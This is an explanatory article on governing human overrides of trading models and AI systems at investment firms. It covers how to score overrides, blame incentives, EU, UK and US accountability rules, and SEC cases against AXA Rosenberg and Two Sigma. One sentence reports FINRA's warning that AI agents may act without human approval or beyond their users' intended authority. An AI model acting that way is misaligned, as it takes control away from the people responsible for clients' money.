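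Timing probably helps explain the grader's favorable reviews. It reviewed sales from the previous two days, before most of the later gains had happened, so it could not see how much the sales would give up. A firm that reviews overrides at the end of each month would have the same problem with any signal whose results take a year to appear.

The $19,900 also overstates the cost of selling. It is the full gain to the end of the study, in a period when the S&P 500 rose 12.4%, and it leaves out what the system later earned on the proceeds. Over 20 days, the sold stocks beat the index by only 0.44% on average.

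The choice of measure even changes which sales look worse. Steward also sold some shares automatically when their price fell to a set level. Those shares gained only another $700 by the end of the study, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the automatic sales worked better than the agents' decisions. But over the first 20 days, the same shares beat the index by 4.06%, far more than the shares the agents chose to sell. The evidence is too mixed to show that fixed rules lead to better sales than judgement. The conflict between the two results is a strong reason to write the scoring date and the comparison into the log beforehand, because someone who picks them later can reach either conclusion.

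Blocked purchases are even easier to overlook than early sales, since they leave nothing in the accounts. To catch them, Steward's program made a list every evening of stocks that had moved at least 8% in five days and that the system didn't own. Such a list is useful for finding blind spots but is a poor way to judge vetoes, because if a firm reviews only the winners it missed, every veto looks like a mistake. The shadow portfolio avoids this problem because it also holds the blocked stocks that fell.

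Overrides made during a single crisis can amount to one decision, so counting them separately can overstate the evidence. Suppose managers make 50 overrides in a year, and 30 of them are vetoes of airline and hotel shares during the same month of panic. If the results of those 30 have an average correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about two, independent overrides. The year then has at most about 22 independent results. A firm should report its results with and without the largest cluster. If the benefit disappears when the crisis overrides are removed, the firm has evidence only that its managers were right about that crisis.

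The simplest safeguard is to keep people with a stake in an override from scoring it. A program can calculate the returns from prices and the log. Someone who neither requested nor approved the override can judge whether the prediction behind it came true, ideally without knowing whether the override made money.

### Reading the override rate

An override rate means little unless the firm says what it is a percentage of. If a model issues 10,000 signals and analysts dispute 300 of them, 50 overrides are 0.5% of all signals but 17% of the disputed ones. The rate among disputed signals is more useful for judging how managers settle conflicts, while the rate among all signals is more useful for judging how closely the fund follows its model.

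Counting overrides can also understate their importance. At Zalando, prices set by people made up about 7% of daily price observations but about 15% of revenue. Steward's risk manager rejected only four of 90 plans, but it also made 146 smaller changes to individual entries. A firm should therefore track the share of the fund's money that overrides have moved, and count partial changes as well as vetoes.

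Under the 2011 guidance, frequent overrides and consistently helpful ones were both reasons to rebuild a model, but a fund should consider frequency and results together. If managers override often and add value after costs, they probably know something the model should include. If they override often and lose money, the firm should look at who is overriding and why before it changes the model. If they override rarely and get good results, this suggests they are choosing their cases well, and the firm can leave them alone.

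An override rate near zero may mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. Suppose past audits have found faulty data behind 1% of signals. Among 500 signals there should be about five faults, and the chance of none is less than 1%. If the managers have approved all 500, they have almost certainly missed at least one. The firm can confirm this by planting known errors in a practice run, with no real orders, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

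A change in override policy may also change the rate, even if the model and its users' attention stay the same. Under the EU banking authority's *Guidelines on PD Estimation, LGD Estimation and Treatment Defaulted Exposures* (EBA, 2017), which cover credit models, banks that have changed their override policy should analyse how this affected the number and scope of overrides. If a fund starts requiring a second signature at 0.25% instead of 0.5%, overrides may become rarer because they take more effort.

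### Changing the model and people's authority

Reason codes show what to fix first. If managers keep overriding the model because it doesn't account for signed contracts, the developers can try adding contracts as an input. If the overrides mostly correct faulty figures, the firm needs better data, because a new model would use the same figures. Some knowledge, such as an analyst's opinion of a new chief executive, may be too rare or too hard to record as data. In that case the firm should keep allowing the override and leave the model unchanged.

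Firms often change too little when they fix a model. CFA Institute's *Did the Manager Change the Model or Just the Settings?* (2026), an opinion article based on dozens of managers' letters to investors after losses, argues that most managers adjust settings, such as how much past data the model uses, and leave its assumptions untouched. For example, if the model that counted a factory sale as lasting profit averaged profits over three years instead of one, the error would shrink and overrides might become less frequent for a while. The error would go away only when the model separated one-off gains from lasting profit.

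A firm should test a revised model against the old one. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance called for banks to run the original and adjusted models side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. A firm should also check that a change affects decisions, as Steward's first quarterly review shows. The system found that 14 of 20 purchases it had graded wrong shared one cause, which was buying despite a serious warning in the news. It proposed a new instruction to treat such warnings as a reason to buy less, but an automatic check rejected the text for being too long.

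The researchers then replayed the mornings of the bad purchases with and without the instruction, at a cost of about $17. Of the ten flagged purchases that the system still proposed without the instruction, eight stayed almost the same size with it, so it would have done very little. In the next quarter, wrong purchases with this cause fell from 14 to three even though the instruction wasn't in use. If it had been, it would have looked like a great success.

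After a major rebuild of the model, earlier overrides are weaker evidence of whether future ones will help, because managers were correcting a model that no longer exists. This is why the log records the model's version.

Individual authority is harder to adjust fairly, because one person produces so few results. A manager who makes ten overrides a year would need a century to reach 1,024. The firm can still use a short record if it gives it little weight. Suppose true skill varies between managers with a standard deviation of 1%, around an average of 0.5%, while single results vary by 8%. The best estimate of one manager's skill is:

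estimate = 0.5% + *n* / (*n* + 64) × (manager's average − 0.5%)

The 64 is the ratio of the two variances, 8² to 1². A manager whose first 20 overrides gained 4% on average has an estimated skill of about 1.3%. That justifies trusting the manager somewhat more than a colleague, but not letting the manager override the model without limits. The firm can only guess the spread of true skill until it has several years of records.

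Changes in authority should therefore depend mostly on what the firm can observe sooner. A new portfolio manager might start with a limit of 0.1% of the fund per override and earn the standard 0.25% after 30 scored predictions that came true about as often as the manager said they would. Someone who files entries late, cites evidence that doesn't check out or repeatedly requests amounts just under the signature threshold should lose part of the limit, even after a profitable year. A run of losses is a weaker reason to cut the limit if the manager's reasons were sound and the predictions accurate, and managers who expect to be punished for such losses may fail to override when they should. These changes should not remove anyone's emergency power to reduce risk.

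Showing managers their own records may help even if their limits stay the same. Walters and Fernbach found that investors became less overconfident and traded less often after seeing their actual past returns. They studied trading in general, not overrides, but a firm could give each manager a quarterly page comparing their results with the shadow portfolio's at almost no cost.

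## Who answers for the outcome

An override log records who made a decision, but not who should bear the consequences. In the medical-equipment example, the analyst, the portfolio manager and the committee all helped keep $15 million more in the stock than the model proposed. If the stock falls 30% while the fund's other holdings stay level, the override will have cost the fund's clients $4.5 million.

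Legal liability for that loss, any cut in pay or authority, and the job of explaining it may fall to different parties. The firm is liable only if it broke a duty to its clients, for example by misleading them or exceeding the limits in their contract, and a fall in the share price doesn't prove that it did. The committee weighed real news against the model's signal, so the clients would probably have no claim. The firm decides pay and discipline, and it could reasonably cut the portfolio manager's bonus if the request left out bad news the manager knew about, even if no client could sue over it. The manager should explain the holding to clients in either case, because doing so doesn't admit fault.

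A fault in the model can change who is responsible. If a coding error had caused the model to sell a good stock, the firm might owe its clients compensation and the developer might have to account for the testing, while the manager who followed the signal would have done nothing wrong.

### Blame after four outcomes

A manager can follow the model or override it, and either decision can gain or lose. Here, a decision loses if the alternative would have done better. There is little research on how investment firms assign blame in these four cases, so studies of algorithms in other fields are the best guide.

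A manager who followed the model and lost money can say she followed the firm's procedure. People then tend to blame the model, and a firm that investigates its model after every wrong signal may soon abandon a sound one. If the loss looks obvious in hindsight, colleagues may instead ask why the manager didn't stop the trade, and next time she may override the model at the slightest doubt.

Blame probably falls most heavily on a manager who overrode the model and lost. The log holds one person's name and reasons, and the shadow portfolio shows exactly what the decision cost. The manager's safest response is to stop overriding, even with good evidence. Let *q* be the chance that an override is right, *B*o the blame for a failed override and *B*f the blame for following a wrong signal. A manager who wants only to avoid blame will override if:

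*q* > *B*o / (*B*o + *B*f)

If a failed override brings three times as much blame as wrongly following the model, the manager needs to be 75% sure the analyst is right before overriding. An analyst with a relevant new fact might have a 62% chance of being right, as in the earlier example, and the manager would still follow the model. If the blame is equal, the threshold falls to 50%, which is correct when the two mistakes cost clients the same amount.

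A firm can't avoid the problem by allowing only good overrides. If each override has a 62% chance of success, there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten will fail.

The opposite danger arises when a manager overrides the model and gains. The manager can easily explain the success and may be promoted for it, even if the stock fell for a reason nobody had predicted. Suppose praise for a successful override matters three times as much to the manager as blame for any mistake, including following a wrong signal, and following a correct signal earns nothing. The manager then does better by overriding whenever the override has more than a 20% chance of being right, and so will bet against a model that is nearly 80% likely to be correct.

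When a manager follows the model and the trade makes money, nobody has much reason to review the decision. But the model may have bought the stock because of a false earnings figure, and the price may have risen anyway. If half of such faulty trades make money, a firm that investigates only losses will miss half of the faults. The manager also comes to believe that approving signals without reading them does no harm.

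A firm can counter these habits by reviewing a random sample of all four outcomes. It can judge single decisions on the evidence available at the time, and let returns affect pay only when measured over many decisions. Returns still have to matter, because a manager who writes well can make a bad override sound justified.

### The nearest human

If a firm always blames the person who approved the trade, it may blame someone who could hardly have prevented the loss. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, this may happen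 by accident or by intention.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the argument to AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that could harm the patient, the blame falls on the nurse, whose job is now to catch the chatbot's mistakes. The paper also quotes Elish on aviation: if an autopilot hasn't failed in a way that counts as a failure under its certification, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

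A portfolio manager can end up in the same position. A manager who approves 400 signals in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each. If one of the companies turns out to be a fraud, the records will show that the manager approved the purchase, but they may not show that the signal came without an explanation or that reading the company's accounts would have taken all afternoon.

Elish's argument concerns responsibility without control, so it applies less well to someone like Schwarte, who had six months, a stated reason for the signal and full authority over the Apple holding. Many portfolio managers have a great deal of control.

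Naming nobody would not help either. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing emergencies, draws on Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of responsibility gaps, in which there is nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. The last kind could easily arise at a fund that blends its forecasts by formula, because the analyst and the model's developers may each assume that the other will catch a bad figure. To address these gaps, the paper requires a responsible person or institution that understands the system, and a system that responds to relevant facts and human reasons.

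The two positions are compatible if the named person has the information, time and authority to decide differently. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system limited its overseers to six, four, two or one choices, to see how this affected their sense of responsibility, particularly when the system was wrong. The paper recommends that designers keep users from treating the AI as a moral agent and give overseers enough knowledge and influence to be genuinely responsible. A screen with only an "approve" button meets neither recommendation.

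A firm could divide responsibility according to what each person can know and change:

| Person | Answers for | Does not answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code that does what the firm says it does, with no unapproved changes | One forecast that proves wrong |
| Analyst | The facts, their source and an honest forecast | The size of the fund's position |
| Portfolio manager | The choice between signal and recommendation, and the reasons for it | Faults hidden in the model's code |
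| Approver of a large override | Whether the evidence justified the size | Facts that the request concealed |
| Senior executive | Enough staff, time and authority for the checks to work | Each individual trade |

The executive's row matters most in the case of the manager who has 63 seconds for each signal. Whoever set that workload should answer for the missed fraud before the manager does.

### The EU's rules on algorithms

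EU law places most of the responsibility on the firm. If its trading counts as algorithmic, the firm must also test its programs, limit its orders and assess itself every year. In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA treats trading as algorithmic when a program sets the terms of the order. A tool that only informs a trader of an investment opportunity is outside the definition, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either.

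| How the fund trades | Algorithmic? |
|---|---|
| The model rates a stock a sell, a manager chooses the amount and a trader enters the order by hand | No |
| The same, but a program splits the order and times each part | Yes |
| The model sets an order to sell 40,000 shares and the manager approves it | Yes |
| People set every term of the order, and a program only sends it to a trading venue | No |

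A manager's approval makes no difference in the third case, so a veto is a useful check but doesn't exempt the firm from the rules.

The boundary is less clear when a model recommends a holding and a manager turns the recommendation into an order. ESMA's list of algorithmic activities includes quantitative models that don't execute trades but influence algorithmic decisions about them. ESMA also says that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. A firm that claims to be outside the rules should be able to show that people set the terms of each order.

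Firms that manage only funds often hold a different kind of licence and may be exempt from the general rules for investment firms. ESMA notes that the requirements on algorithmic trading still apply to exempt firms that are members of a trading venue.

ESMA holds a firm that buys an algorithm from a vendor "fully and solely responsible" for it, and expects the firm to understand and control how it works. The contract must give the firm access to test documents and records and let it suspend or stop the trading without the vendor's consent. If one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it, the executing company is responsible for complying with the rules. If both trade by algorithm, both remain subject to the rules. If the vendor is outside the EU and has no licence there, only the EU firm is responsible.

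These duties are hard to meet with a language model that a vendor can update at any time. ESMA says a firm should consider testing again after certain changes, including the retraining of a machine-learning component. If the vendor retrains the model overnight without notice, the firm may trade the next morning on a version it has not tested. The contract should require notice of updates, or let the firm stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

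ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It infers this from the rule on what compliance staff must understand, but doesn't say how detailed the explanation must be. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive an explanation but nobody can check or contest the decision. A firm should therefore give its explanations to someone who can stop the model.

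Senior management must approve the risk function's annual self-assessment, and internal audit reviews it where the firm has such a function. ESMA wants national supervisors to look at how firms have taken AI into account. Its briefing is not binding, although it is based on a binding regulation. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, advises firms to cover AI specifically in the self-assessment, including AI that runs alongside the trading system.

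The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its strictest requirements short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, and ESMA says algorithmic trading is not currently classed as high-risk. The European authorities review the list of high-risk uses every year. A trading system that interacts directly with people may still have to meet transparency requirements, so the Act could impose requirements on a chatbot that discusses stocks with a fund's clients that don't apply to the fund's stock-picking model.

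### Named managers in Britain

British regulators can hold individual executives to account as well as firms. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm must set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

A losing trade is not a breach, so an executive doesn't become liable whenever a model or an analyst is wrong. But an executive who knows that traders can switch off the limits on a model's orders, and does nothing about it for a year, may have a case to answer if a faulty order then disrupts the market. This applies even if the executive never saw the order, and it would be no defence that the model placed the order without human involvement.

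The meaning of "reasonable steps" is less certain for a black-box model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the FCA does not plan any AI-specific rules and relies on existing ones, including the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which protects retail customers. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called this a "wait-and-see" approach and said that the regulators were not doing enough. According to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, the committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee also wanted regulators to run AI-specific stress tests and to bring the major AI and cloud providers under the regime for critical suppliers.

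Buzzacott's *AI in asset management* notes that the FCA asked the industry in May 2026 what good AI practice looks like, then repeated in June that it would not write AI-specific rules. Even without such rules, a black box is not acceptable in every use. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* reports that David Geale, an executive director at the FCA, has described explainability and governance as non-negotiable, especially where a model's decisions affect consumers or market integrity.

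Since 24 April 2026, a firm that needs a temporary replacement for a senior manager has had 12 weeks to apply for approval. Previously, it had to obtain approval within that time. The FCA lets the candidate act in the role until it decides, and applies the conduct rules for senior managers in the meantime. A stand-in who approves overrides therefore can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the appointment was provisional.

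### Duties in the United States

In the US, a firm that manages clients' money is usually an investment adviser. It has a fiduciary duty to act in clients' best interests and tell them all material facts. It must also have written policies reasonably designed to prevent breaches of the law. These duties are the same whether a model or an analyst chose the stock.

In *Quantitative Investment Models, Errors, and the Federal Securities Laws*, Pittman (2017) argues that the law should treat a model as research. Advisers, not models, exercise discretion over clients' money, so an error in a model resembles a mistake in an analyst's report. If an analyst misreads a company's debts despite taking reasonable care, the adviser doesn't automatically have to compensate clients for the loss. Pittman sees no justification for strict liability (liability without fault) when a programmer makes a similar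 mistake.

The analogy supports treating signals and recommendations equally, and it rules out "the model decided" as an excuse. It is weaker on scale, because an analyst's mistake usually affects one company, while a coding error can affect every stock in hundreds of portfolios. Reasonable care should therefore involve more testing for models. Pittman also had a stake in the subject, having led an adviser that emphasised quantitative strategies and having represented the firm at the centre of the best-known case.

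Brokers have a separate duty to supervise their staff under written procedures. FINRA, the industry body that regulates them, applies its rules to AI as it does to other technology. In its 2026 annual oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended, and that the many steps they take can be hard to trace. FINRA's rules do not cover a fund manager that is only an investment adviser, but they do cover a broker that gives it AI-written research.

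Individual professionals may also answer to the CFA Institute, whose Standard V(A) obliges members to base any investment they recommend on reasonable and sufficient grounds. According to an article on the institute's website, this includes continuing to assess the assumptions and limitations of quantitative models. A member who follows a black-box signal should therefore know how the model has performed, where it tends to fail and whether today's conditions resemble those in its tests, because citing a low score is not enough. The standard applies equally to overrides, so an analyst's confidence isn't a reasonable basis either.

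### AXA Rosenberg's concealed error

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian fund manager, had an escalation rule, but its chairman told staff to keep quiet. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) and in a separate order against the chairman, *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). The firm and Rosenberg settled without admitting or denying the findings.

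The firm's model chose portfolios largely without human involvement. One part forecast returns, another measured risk, and an optimiser balanced the two. In April 2007, two programmers connected a new risk model to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model sent figures as decimals and others as percentages, but the optimiser did not convert the decimals. A risk of 5%, sent as 0.05, would have counted as 0.05%. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to risks that many stocks share, such as a downturn in one industry. No independent reviewer had checked the programmers' code, and the firm's simulations did not detect the error.

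Clients began to complain that their portfolios were too concentrated in certain industries. In June 2009, an employee working on the next version of the model found the error and urged his superiors to fix it immediately. Rosenberg, who had written the original model, said the fix could wait for the new version and told those who knew about the error to keep it to themselves. The employee asked whether the chief investment officer should know, and Rosenberg said no.

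The firm's written policy required staff to report a breakdown in risk controls that caused an actual loss of $25,000 to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. This error cost clients about $217 million. The threshold was clear, but to obey it, employees had to bypass the founder and chairman, who owned or controlled 21% of the firm.

The investment committee was no better a safeguard. The firm told clients that the committee reviewed changes to the model, but the committee rarely met. In September 2009, it approved the change that fixed the error for US portfolios, but some members didn't know that there was an error or that they were voting to correct it. In October, a director asked Rosenberg about the model's poor performance, and he said he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

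An employee finally told the chief executive in November. The firm told the SEC at the end of March 2010, on the day examiners arrived, and its clients two weeks later, more than nine months after the discovery.

The firm repaid the $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and agreed to be barred from the industry. Investors who sued received a further $65 million settlement, according to Insurance Journal (2011), and the firm's assets fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

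One senior executive had argued that the chief executive should know. The SEC (2012) took no action against him, mainly because he was the first to offer to cooperate and gave valuable evidence, but it also noted his advice and his limited role. His case gives people some reason to record a dissent, though doing so may not protect them.

Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's head of enforcement, blamed the secrecy around such models, saying in Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays 242m over quant coding cock up and cover up* that firms often keep them from compliance and risk staff to protect trade secrets, and leave oversight to a few programmers. The settlement required AXA Rosenberg to let employees report problems anonymously to a compliance committee. This lets employees bypass a single obstructive manager, but the committee consisted of senior executives, so the channel would have helped less if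 several of them were obstructive.

Pittman objects that the SEC borrowed its approach from cases about trading errors, such as buying the wrong number of shares, whereas deciding when to correct a model is an investment decision. That is reasonable for a small bug fixed in the ordinary course of work, but it can't excuse telling clients that a risk control worked when it didn't. Pittman's concern about strict liability still has some basis, because the repayment covered the whole period of the error, including the two years before anyone had noticed it. The SEC would have to justify repayment for those two years by pointing to the firm's poor checks, since the firm couldn't have concealed an error it didn't know about.

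### Two Sigma's unauthorised changes

In *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, who built models at the New York investment manager Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. Wu allegedly presented the models' forecasts as original, although his changes had made them closely copy those of other Two Sigma models.

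Copying does harm because a firm relies on different models so that their errors partly offset each other. Suppose a fund gives three models equal weight. If someone secretly makes the third a copy of the first, the first model's output counts for two-thirds of the forecast instead of one-third, and the fund takes larger positions on it than anyone intended. The SEC says that Wu's changes affected the size, concentration and frequency of Two Sigma's trades and cost some clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

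The authorities allege that pay gave Wu a motive. Hedgeweek's *Ex-Two Sigma quant charged with model manipulation in $170m fraud case* (2025) puts his 2022 pay at $23 million. Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day that the SEC filed its civil case, and Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) described Wu as a fugitive. The claims against him remain allegations.

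The SEC had already acted against Two Sigma itself in January 2025. It found that employees had recognised weaknesses in the safeguards around certain models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and settled without admitting or denying the findings. The alleged changes began 32 months after employees had recognised the weaknesses, so fixing the safeguards promptly might have prevented the changes.

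The SEC also found that Two Sigma had violated the commission's whistleblower protection rule by making departing employees declare that they had filed no complaints with government agencies. Employees who can't get a fault fixed inside a firm may need to report it outside, and such a declaration could discourage them from doing so.

An override log alone wouldn't have caught changes like these. When a manager overrides a signal, others can still compare the decision with the model's original output, but editing the model changes that output, and the shadow portfolio then follows the altered signals too. A firm therefore has to restrict who can edit a live model, record every edit automatically and have a second person approve it. It would also help to check whether models that should be independent have begun to produce similar signals.

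In these cases, the SEC pursued the firms, a founder and a developer over concealment, false statements, unauthorised changes and weak controls. It did not charge a portfolio manager merely for acting on a faulty signal, so the person closest to the trade isn't always the one held responsible. It also did not punish anyone for an honest, documented override.

Documenting an override doesn't always make it lawful. AXA Rosenberg's advisers used a model as their only tool for investment decisions and marketed their services on that basis. If a firm tells clients that no person interferes with its model, even a well-reasoned, fully documented override could make that statement false. A firm that wants its managers to be able to override the model should tell its clients.
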